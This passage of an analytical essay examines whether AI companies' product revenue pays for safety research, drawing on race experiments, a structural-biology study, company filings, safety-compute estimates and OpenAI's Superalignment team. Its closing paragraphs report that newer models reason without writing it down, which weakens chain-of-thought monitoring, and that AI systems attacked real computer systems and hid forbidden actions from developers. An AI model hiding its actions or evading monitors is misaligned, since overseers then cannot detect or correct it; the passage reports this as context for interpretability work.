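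This is better evidence that competition itself reduces care, and the journal approved the design and predictions in advance. But guessing wrong about coloured tiles is very different from building an unsafe AI system.

### Structural biologists

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, professionals with careers at stake. These scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing a crystal of the protein, firing X-rays at it and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. They deposit their models in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Scientists who finish second still get some credit, but they are nearly 20 percent less likely to publish in a top journal and their papers receive 21 percent fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a publication of Northwestern University's business school.

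Few other fields have a measure of quality that is separate from importance. Hill and Stein combined three of the archive's measures, which describe how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model predicts data held back from the fitting, and how many of its bond angles are implausible. The archive calculates or checks these itself, so authors can't inflate their own scores.

To measure competition, the researchers looked for cases in which two teams had worked on the same or a very similar protein at the same time, and the second team had already deposited its structure when the first team's came out. They also estimated each protein's potential, meaning how many citations its structure was likely to attract. They based this estimate only on facts scientists knew beforehand, such as the species the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it.

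Proteins near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) were over 60 percent more likely to be in a race than proteins near the bottom (the 10th). Scientists also finished them about two and a half months sooner, in a process that typically takes 1.8 years from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure. The structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which is like dropping from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to roughly the 24th percentile.

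### Competition or difficulty?

Important proteins may be harder to work on, but that seems to explain little of the gap in quality. When Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty, the gap shrank by only about a tenth. It also remained when they compared different projects by the same senior scientist, so it isn't just that careless people choose important proteins.

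Hill and Stein's best comparison uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and have little reason to care about being first. If important proteins are harder to work on, they should be harder for these groups too. The quality of the groups' structures did fall as the proteins' potential rose, but much less than in ordinary laboratories. The difference between the two declines is 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein regard this as a cautious estimate of the effect of competition, since the structural-genomics groups may compete a little as well.

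In a more direct comparison, protein structures that were actually in a race took about five months less than others, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and that actual races are a poor measure of that fear. They therefore compared human proteins with proteins from other species, which attract less competition. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and this extra competition was associated with about two months less work and 0.2 standard deviations lower quality. This method assumes that human proteins differ in quality only because of competition, which is hard to prove.

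Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Half imagined a project that another team was almost certainly working on too, and half imagined one that almost certainly had no rival. Those with a rival expected to spend 11 months on the project, compared with 17 months for those without one. Competition had a much smaller effect on planned care, lowering a score for checks such as repeating key experiments by 3.4 percent. Answers from 8,237 researchers in a wider range of fields followed a similar pattern in most fields. People may not admit to cutting corners in a survey, so the true effect on care could be larger.

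Taken together, the evidence is strong that competition makes scientists hurry, and fairly good that it lowers the quality of their work.

### From these races to AI laboratories

These studies mostly concern how much careful work people do when a rival is close. They support the critics' claim that competition makes people less careful. An AI laboratory could become less careful by spending a smaller share of its resources on safety or by rushing the safety work it still funds. The studies can't show how large the effect would be in such a laboratory. The AI-race players were individuals on a website who had two minutes for each decision, at most a few pounds to gain, and one rival each. They had no investors, regulators or safety staff. A larger prize would probably make people race harder, while laws and reputations might hold them back.

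The AI-race game also misrepresents the danger, because a setback harms only a player who wins or ties, while a global catastrophe would also harm a laboratory that came second. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that with a maximum risk of 90 percent, the best of four simple strategies is to start with Safe and then copy the rival, partly because a player who stays half a step behind can never suffer a setback.

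In structural biology, later teams have redone many of the poor structures, and Hill and Stein estimate that the best later versions recover about three quarters of the quality lost to racing. The first improvement appeared after an average of 3.1 years, and the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. AI companies can likewise fix many faults in a product after release, but not the irreversible damage that defines T.

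Structural biologists once had an informal custom. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually left it to finish the work. Hill and Stein report that this became too difficult to enforce as the field grew and fewer structures remained unsolved, and scientists now keep their projects secret. If early sales attract more AI companies, informal restraint among them will probably be harder to maintain for the same reason.

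None of these studies tests whether income from early sales pays for safety. In the AI-race game, Unsafe choices earn more in each round, as a hurried product might, but players can't spend the money to lower their risk or move faster. The students with the coloured tiles couldn't buy extra information either. The study of structural biologists comes closest, since a successful paper helps a scientist win grants, but Hill and Stein measured the quality of structures, not how the winners used later funding.

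A proper test would let players spend what they earn each round on either moving faster or reducing their risk of a setback. Defenders of early sales would expect players who earned more at the start to spend enough on safety to end up with a lower risk. Critics would expect those players to spend most of their earnings on speed, especially when a rival was close.

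## Company accounts: who pays for research

Unlike the players in these experiments, AI laboratories can use the money they earn to fund research. The claim that customers pay for this research can be checked against the laboratories' accounts.

Customers paid for less than half of OpenAI's research in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $7 billion on compute that year, $5 billion of it on research and development (R&D) and $2 billion on inference. Revenue was around $3.7 billion. After paying for inference, OpenAI had less than $2 billion left for R&D compute and staff, and investors covered the rest.

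### How Epoch AI reached its figures

Epoch AI relied on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shared with investors in September 2024. The reports put training compute at $3 billion, inference at $1.8 billion and research compute at $1 billion. The research figure was an accounting charge, because OpenAI was spreading that cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it took the $1 billion charge to mean $2 billion of actual spending. If OpenAI used three years, the charge would mean $3 billion of spending, and the R&D total would be $6 billion.

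The documents also contained forecasts for the last quarter of 2024. The inference figure probably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI considers the total plausible because OpenAI was making large losses on its $3.7 billion of revenue.

Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs for all the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million, roughly a tenth of the R&D money. That total is far from exact. For GPT-4.5, Epoch estimated 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at a rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, which gives a range of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. But even if the true total for all the models were twice Epoch's estimate, four fifths of the R&D money would have gone to other work. That work could be anything from a trial run for the next product to an experiment on a basic question, and the accounts don't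 separate them.

Epoch AI has since made similar estimates for Anthropic, again from press reports, and for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The last column below is calculated from Epoch AI's figures.

| | Revenue ($ million) | Inference ($ million) | R&D compute ($ million) | Revenue left after inference, as a share of R&D compute |
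|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3,700 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 38% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,500 | 2,700 | 4,100 | 44% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 53 | 38 | 142 | 11% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 27 | 9 | 183 | 10% |

The last column makes all four companies look better off than they are, because it leaves out salaries and every other cost. Even so, none of them earned enough from customers to pay for half of its R&D compute.

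Denain and Wu looked for signs that MiniMax and Z.ai may need less research because they can copy what works at the frontier. They compared the share of R&D compute that went to final training runs, which should be higher at companies that do less research. It was 22.6 percent at MiniMax, which fits the idea, but 12.3 percent at Z.ai, close to OpenAI's 9.6 percent. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

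OpenAI's revenue grew to $13.07 billion in 2025, but its costs were $34 billion, according to a leaked financial statement cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 budget, and divides the 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, which implies about $8 billion for each. After paying for inference, OpenAI would have had about $5 billion of its revenue left, enough to cover a little over half the cost of R&D compute, before salaries.

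*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at over $40 billion a year by August 2026. This is still less than the $50 billion for compute.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's position was similar until 2026, when it changed quickly. The evidence is in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to prepare for selling shares to the public, and in the November amendments.

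In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $1.163 billion and spent $2.334 billion on compute and infrastructure, so revenue covered about half of that expense. In the first half of 2026, revenue was $16.286 billion and the expense was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue was then about 1.8 times the expense.

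| | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 0.63 | −8.1 |
| January to March 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.40 | −1.7 |
| April to June 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 | +1.0 |
| July to September 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 | −0.6 |

Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, relays the 2025 figures from a draft of the filing that Reuters saw. The quarterly figures come mostly from the research firm Sacra, with some subtraction to separate the first quarter from the second.

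Judged against the figures in the draft, Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending ($6.8 billion) was only about 7 percent too low, but its estimate of the company's total expenses ($9.7 billion) was almost a quarter too low.

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, much worse than its operating results. But $72.4 billion of that reflects a rise in the value of notes and other instruments that investors can turn into shares. These became worth more as Anthropic did, and accounting rules record the increase as a loss, although the company paid nobody that money.

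In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) uses the amended filing to identify two main causes of the third-quarter operating loss. Anthropic rented $5 billion of compute at short notice, which cost significantly more than compute under its long contracts. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

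Cash flow is a better guide to whether customers are covering Anthropic's expenses. According to Sacra, the company's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, whereas a year earlier they had used $2 billion more than they brought in. Cash flow looks better than the operating result partly because Anthropic pays its staff largely in shares. Stock made up $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion it spent on personnel in the third quarter, Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Customers now pay for the chips, but existing shareholders still pay for much of the researchers' time, because each new share makes theirs a smaller part of the company.

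### How much compute serves paying customers

Gan estimates that serving customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. Revenue that covered the whole compute bill would therefore also have paid for some research.

The limits follow from Anthropic's margins, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI cites a margin of 40 percent. Serving customers therefore cost 60 percent of $4.6 billion in revenue, or about $2.75 billion, which is 38 percent of the $7.33 billion spent on compute and infrastructure. For 2026, Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* cites a margin of 85 percent from the filing. The cost was then 15 percent of $16.3 billion in revenue, or about $2.4 billion, which is 27 percent of $8.945 billion. These percentages are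 upper limits because the cost of serving customers normally includes expenses besides compute, such as payment fees and support.

Besides research, the remainder includes free users and internal use, as Gan acknowledges, and some infrastructure that isn't compute. In 2025 these other uses may have taken about $0.5 billion of the $7.33 billion, if Anthropic spent $2.75 billion on paying customers and the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI counts as R&D. That is about a tenth of the spending outside paid service. The figures come from different sources, though, and the proportion may have changed since, as Anthropic's own engineers came to use its models much more.

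The limits also allow a direct test of the claim that customers fund research. In 2025, Anthropic had about $1.8 billion in customer revenue left after the cost of serving customers, enough to pay for 40 percent of its other compute, which cost roughly $4.6 billion. In the first half of 2026, it had $13.8 billion left, enough to pay for its $6.5 billion of other compute twice.

Anthropic still made an operating loss in those six months because it spent another $8 billion on staff and other expenses. But the defenders' claim that sales pay for research, which was not true of Anthropic in 2025, became roughly true in 2026. On the available figures, it has never been true of OpenAI.

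### Sales that persuade investors

Sales can also fund research by attracting investment. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion in total and still has $131 billion, so it has used only about $10 billion of its investors' money. Sacra puts the total raised lower, at about $125 billion.

Anthropic's cash and short-term investments grew from $20.3 billion at the end of 2025 to about $132 billion nine months later. Of the increase, $6.6 billion came from its operations and nearly all the rest came from investors and lenders, including $30 billion from a funding round in February 2026 and $65 billion from another in May.

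Investors' money helps Anthropic obtain compute for research even though most of it is still in the bank. Suppliers are more willing to build data centres for a customer with $132 billion than for one with little cash in reserve.

Anthropic also gets compute with money that never passes through its accounts. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, it announced plans for $50 billion of computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that other companies borrowed nearly all of that amount. A company created for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the loans, and if it stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips. Separate companies borrowed about $15.2 billion in a similar way to build the data centres.

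Lenders relied on other companies as well as Anthropic. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips are sold, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion borrowed for chips. Lenders charged 5.75 percent on the largest part of the protected debt and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection. Epoch AI points out that the protected lenders also get repaid first, so Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference in rates. Google gave similar support to the data centres. In October 2026 Broadcom made a larger promise of the same kind, for a chip lease worth $63 billion.

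Much of the early borrowing came before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026, so lenders were paying for research based on the customers they expected Anthropic to have later. Existing sales presumably helped persuade them, as did the credit of two large suppliers, but it is hard to say how much each contributed.

This makes the critics' worry about investment more concrete, because such deals give suppliers a reason to want the building to continue.

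### Fixed bills and the freedom to slow down

By November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). In a draft that Reuters saw, Anthropic listed at least $518 billion in commitments to six partners. About 80 percent of that sum was either non-cancelable or payable regardless of how much compute Anthropic used.

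Comparing the whole sum with Anthropic's cash exaggerates the problem, because some payments are not due until 2045. According to Sacra, Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026 and a total of about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Payments after those 12 months therefore average about $116 billion a year through 2030.

If Anthropic stopped selling, its cash and short-term investments would cover these payments for about a year and a half, or less after paying its staff. If, more realistically, it kept selling but stopped growing, revenue at the third-quarter rate would be about $68 billion a year. That would nearly cover the first year's payments but then fall short by almost $50 billion a year, before salaries. So Anthropic can pay for the contracts it has signed only if its sales grow or investors give it more money.

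It had reasons to sign them. Suppliers need years of notice to build data centres, and renting compute at the last minute proved expensive in the third quarter. So a laboratory has to guess how many customers it will have. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO reveals the compute gamble that could sink any AI company* (2026) quotes the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, on how quickly small differences in growth compound. In an invented example, sales that grow 10 percent a month multiply by 5.6 in 18 months, and sales that grow 15 percent multiply by 12.4. A laboratory that buys chips for the faster growth but gets the slower has more than twice the compute it can sell.

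But these contracts are for chips, and they don't oblige Anthropic to train stronger models. It could move chips from capability research to customers, which would slow that research and bring in more money. If paying customers used about 27 percent of the compute in early 2026, there was plenty left to move. The commitments mainly stop a laboratory from using less compute in total.

But customers may not want that much access to a model that has stopped improving, and Kahn stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. At the end of September, they had contracted for $13.8 billion of future purchases, about a fifth of what Anthropic owed its suppliers over the next year. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue. Competition is already affecting prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price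 cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

The commitments are therefore a much larger obstacle to slowing down alone than to slowing down under a common rule. That fits Anthropic's statement in the filing that the whole industry would have to pace itself. It also supports the critics, because early sales have left Anthropic with commitments that make slowing down alone more costly than it was in 2022.

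Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. They could cite that duty if shareholders complained about a delay, but the company would still owe its suppliers the same amount.

The income also creates smaller pressures. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Stricter enforcement would cost the company some of that revenue.

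### Dependence on markets

In October 2026, shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which supply computing infrastructure for AI, fell by more than 30 percent. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, links the fall to investors comparing spending on AI infrastructure with the revenue it produces.

A fall like this affects a laboratory indirectly. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of their compute, some of it from companies such as CoreWeave. A supplier whose shares fall finds it harder to raise money for new data centres, and the laboratories may then have to wait longer or pay more for compute. Larger suppliers are also exposed, though less so. In June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. After that, they would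 have to draw on savings or outside money to keep building at the same rate.

If a laboratory pays its researchers in shares and the shares lose half their value, it has to issue twice as many or pay more in cash to offer the same salary.

Anthropic could still turn to the stock market after the October fall. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, it proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees, a little less than the commitments due in the next year. Anthropic also had cash, so a few bad months would not have forced it to cut research. OpenAI is more dependent on investors' patience because its costs in 2025 were more than two and a half times its revenue.

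A longer slump would probably delay T by reducing the supply of new chips, but it would also threaten the share of resources that goes to safety and fundamental research. A laboratory can't quickly cut the compute it has already contracted for, and dismissing researchers would save little, since Anthropic's entire personnel expense in the third quarter was only about 17 percent of its compute bill. It could raise cash fastest by moving chips from research to customers. Critics would expect work without a product date to lose its chips first. That seems likely, though no frontier laboratory has been through a slump long enough to test it.

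### What would have happened without products

Accounts record what a company earned and spent, but they can't show what it would have raised and spent if it had sold nothing. The case for early sales depends on comparing the two.

Even the use of additional revenue is hard to trace. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute and infrastructure expense by $4.3 billion, while its spending on staff fell slightly. Most of the added revenue evidently went to compute. But some of that compute served the new customers, and some was bought in place of cheaper capacity that Anthropic could not get in time. The accounts don't show how much compute went to researchers, or how research compute was divided between safety and capability. Anthropic has published figures on that division separately.

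It is also unclear how much investors would have given Anthropic without products. Its first round raised $124 million for research in 2021, before it had any. Later rounds were hundreds of times larger and came as revenue grew rapidly, which suggests that sales persuaded investors. But a better model attracts both customers and investors, so some of the money might have come even without sales.

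The cost of frontier research also depends on what rivals spend. Anthropic's compute cost $433 million in all of 2023, as You reports, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Investors could cover the 2023 cost, which was larger than the company's 2024 revenue, but only a company with customers, or with investors who expect many customers, can cover the 2026 cost.

If no laboratory had sold its models, the frontier would probably have moved more slowly, and a laboratory could have stayed at the frontier with much less money. Researchers would have had weaker models to study, which defenders of early sales consider a serious loss. But part of the income that now pays for frontier research goes towards keeping up with competitors that also sell their models, and no one can tell from Anthropic's accounts how large that part is.

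## How much goes to safety and long-term research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how it divides its research and development compute. Safety work used about 6 percent from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research used about 12 percent. The two categories may overlap, because AI agents can run safety experiments.

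Anthropic released the estimate days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to slow down together. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company tracks compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to AI research. But classifying how chips are used is harder than counting them. Anthropic's figure relies on best-effort labels, and some work, such as RLHF, serves both safety and capability.

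Dean and Larsen describe how to get a more reliable number. A company would log who started each research job, on which chips, and with what code and data. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs, an outside auditor would check the result, and the company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had counted as non-capability work. They think a company could still get around the basic version, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the scheme could easily detect the cut in their example, from 66 to 20 percent of compute for capability research. But a reported safety share of 6 percent could be anywhere from zero to 12 percent.

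A single week may also be unusual. If a training run using 30 percent of research chips had ended just before July 13 and left those chips idle, the same safety work would have made up 8.6 percent of the research compute in use. Anthropic also expects its numbers to change if laboratories coordinate on pace, which suggests that competition affects them.

Safety's share of compute can also be smaller than its share of effort, because many safety experiments study a finished model, which takes far fewer chips than training one. If the average capability researcher used ten times as much compute as the average safety researcher (an invented ratio), a laboratory that used 6 percent of its research compute for safety would have about 39 percent of its researchers working on it.

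### A smaller share of a larger total

A laboratory can devote a smaller share of its compute spending to safety every year and still do more safety research, if its total compute spending grows fast enough. The table shows a hypothetical laboratory that halves its safety share each year while its compute spending grows roughly fourfold a year, Anthropic's recent rate.

| | Total compute | Safety share | Safety compute |
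|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Year 2 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Year 3 | 1,600 | 5% | 80 |

Anthropic has almost certainly increased its safety compute in absolute terms. If research and development took between half and three quarters of the $9.9 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and the July estimate of safety's share held for the whole quarter, safety research used about $300 million to $450 million of compute. Anthropic's entire computing bill for 2023 was $433 million, or about $108 million a quarter. Even if all of that had gone to safety, the 2026 quarterly figure would be roughly three to four times as high. The July estimate covers only one point in time, however, so it can't show whether the safety share has risen or fallen.

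This supports the defenders' claim that a richer laboratory does more safety research each year. But less may get done before T, because capability research speeds up too. Suppose T arrives when the field has done 100 units of capability research, enough to make a dangerous system possible. A poor field that does 10 units of capability research and 2 of safety research a year reaches T after ten years, with 20 units of safety research done. A rich field that does 50 and 5 reaches T after two years, with only 10 units done.

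In this example, the amount of safety research done before T depends only on the ratio between the two kinds of research. Making both ten times larger would only bring T sooner. The example leaves out any gain from studying better models. The absolute amount of safety research also matters more for a single laboratory that can't influence T. The ratio is the better measure for the whole field, and 6 percent is much less reassuring than several hundred million dollars a quarter.

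### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI once promised a larger share. In July 2023, seven months after launching ChatGPT, it announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years, and it wanted to solve the core technical problems in that time. The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute.

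That wording left much unspecified. The 20 percent applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not to compute it acquired later. OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem, not to the team. It called the team its chief bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute, so their work could count too. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said nobody ever told the team how OpenAI would calculate the amount. The pledge could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

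OpenAI's growth also shrank the share of its compute needed to keep the promise. If its compute had doubled every year from July 2023, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would have been 10 percent of the total after one year, 5 percent after two and 2.5 percent after three. Its spending on compute grew faster than that between 2024 and 2026.

Even so, about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more chips in between, but the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The team did publish some research, including experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation from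 April 2026, puts the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

A share that small could have been consistent with a pledge to provide most of the compute in the fourth year. But in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its other members, about 25 people. Because OpenAI had promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, other teams could still have used it. The reports are therefore good evidence of what the Superalignment team received, but not of what the whole company spent on the problem.

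Leike blamed OpenAI's priorities, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities until they reached a breaking point. The Decoder reports that he also complained that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that its research had become harder and harder to do.

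OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. In a public reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and wrote that the company had to keep increasing its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about making future ones safe.

Leike's complaint is unusually direct evidence that a frontier laboratory neglected safety research in favour of products, and five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's account of the compute shortage. But OpenAI spent far more on research compute than on inference in 2024, so the chips his team couldn't get probably went mainly to other researchers rather than to customers. Product pressure could still have determined which researchers got them, since better models bring in more customers.

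OpenAI's internal politics also contributed to the team's compute shortage. According to the same five sources, the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members dismissed Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, which left the team without the one member influential enough to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning, so the dispute can't be the whole explanation.

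Altman may also have doubted the value of the research. He told the New Yorker that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety, so he might have given the team few chips even if OpenAI had sold nothing. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company or both. Their anonymity makes their figures hard to check, though sources with a true account would also be likely to ask for it.

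### A third of the budget

Gan cites Bengio and colleagues, who in 2024 called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is more than five times Anthropic's 6 percent, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because a budget includes salaries as well as chips, and ethical use is broader than safety research.

However, Anthropic couldn't raise safety to a third of its combined spending on staff and research compute just by moving people to safety research; it would have to move chips as well. It spent $1.7 billion on all its personnel in the third quarter of 2026. Even if every employee had worked on safety, and research compute was again between half and three quarters of the compute bill, safety would have accounted for only 24 to 30 percent of the combined spending.

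OpenAI's 20 percent is harder to compare with this target because it applied to a fixed amount of compute from 2023. A laboratory devoting a third of its research budget to safety would have to increase safety spending every time the budget grew. Promising a share of the budget is therefore more demanding than promising a fixed amount, and more useful if the ratio of safety to capability research is what matters.

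### What companies publish

Publications cover a longer period than one week of compute and include more companies. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as work on safety or reliability.

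Safety papers made up about 15 percent of the companies' output (383 of 2,540) and 12 percent of the universities' (795 of 6,899). By this measure, companies that sell AI do not neglect safety more than universities do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each received far more citations for their safety papers than any of the universities did.

A company's published papers can overstate the share of its research that goes to safety, because it has good commercial reasons to keep capability research secret. Suppose a company finishes 6 safety projects and 94 capability projects, and publishes 5 of the safety projects and 28 of the capability projects. Safety then makes up 15 percent of its papers but only 6 percent of its projects. If the company publishes less of its capability research, the safety share of its papers rises even if it does no more safety research.

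The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and left research on ethics and bias to universities. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' dealt with risks of deployed AI that Strauss and colleagues consider serious, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, invented facts and copyright violations.

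Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial incentives. A company that studies its own product's harms may find evidence that puts off customers or leads to stricter regulation. But they also say that concern about existential risk, which is not a commercial motive, has drawn attention away from harms in use. Someone mainly worried about existential risk might welcome the change.

These findings also complicate the prediction that customers pull safety work towards everyday faults. Companies published relatively little on such faults, but they may study and fix them without writing papers, and a count of publications would miss that work.

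Secrecy also weakens Altman's argument that society learns from early release. Companies can see how people use their models, but independent researchers have little access to that data. Even a company's own analysis can be incomplete. In 2025, according to Strauss and colleagues, Anthropic's Clio system analysed conversations from its consumer app but not traffic from businesses that connected their own software to its models.

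A smaller count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), looks at changes over time. It used a Google model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers from their titles. Safety's share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind.

Anthropic's safety share fell while its sales were growing quickly, as critics would predict, but OpenAI's share rose while its sales were growing too, even though it had closed the Superalignment team. The author suggests that Anthropic's share may have fallen simply because its product teams began to publish more. The count's biggest fault, according to the author, is that it gives a short blog post the same weight as the result of several years' research. The count is too crude to settle whether sales reduce the safety share.

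### Research without a product date

Fundamental research is even harder to measure, because companies don't usually report it separately. The available evidence comes from individual laboratories, where the effects of commercial pressure are hard to separate from other causes.

The pressure seems to have affected publication at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues cite an April 2025 Financial Times report as evidence that companies increasingly keep their findings to themselves. Current and former DeepMind researchers told the newspaper that, to protect its lead over competitors, the company had made publishing harder and could hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

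These limits don't necessarily reduce the amount of fundamental research DeepMind does, but they delay other people's use of it. The delay could help safety by slowing rivals' progress on capabilities, or harm it by withholding findings that would make their models less dangerous. The person who made the smaller publication count knows safety researchers at DeepMind who reported more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. This is second-hand evidence from a few people, but it suggests that the limits also apply to safety research.

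Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) also lost staff. Meta founded the lab in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and for years the lab published most of its work openly. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR, but spared a new team that was building its frontier models. The next month, LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company.

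Sales of AI models can't explain much of FAIR's decline, although the decline fits the crowding-out argument. Meta earned its money from advertising and gave away the weights of its main language models, so competition to build better models seems a more likely cause than demand from paying customers. LeCun also left partly over a disagreement about which research would work. He believed that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence and wanted to pursue a different approach.

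For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise, but its original long-term programme is no longer its main focus.

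Lindsey gives technical reasons for the change. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has worked better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these translations, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

The work has also become more urgent. Developers often look for signs of bad behaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide actions their developers had forbidden. To explain such incidents, investigators need to know what was happening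 inside the model.

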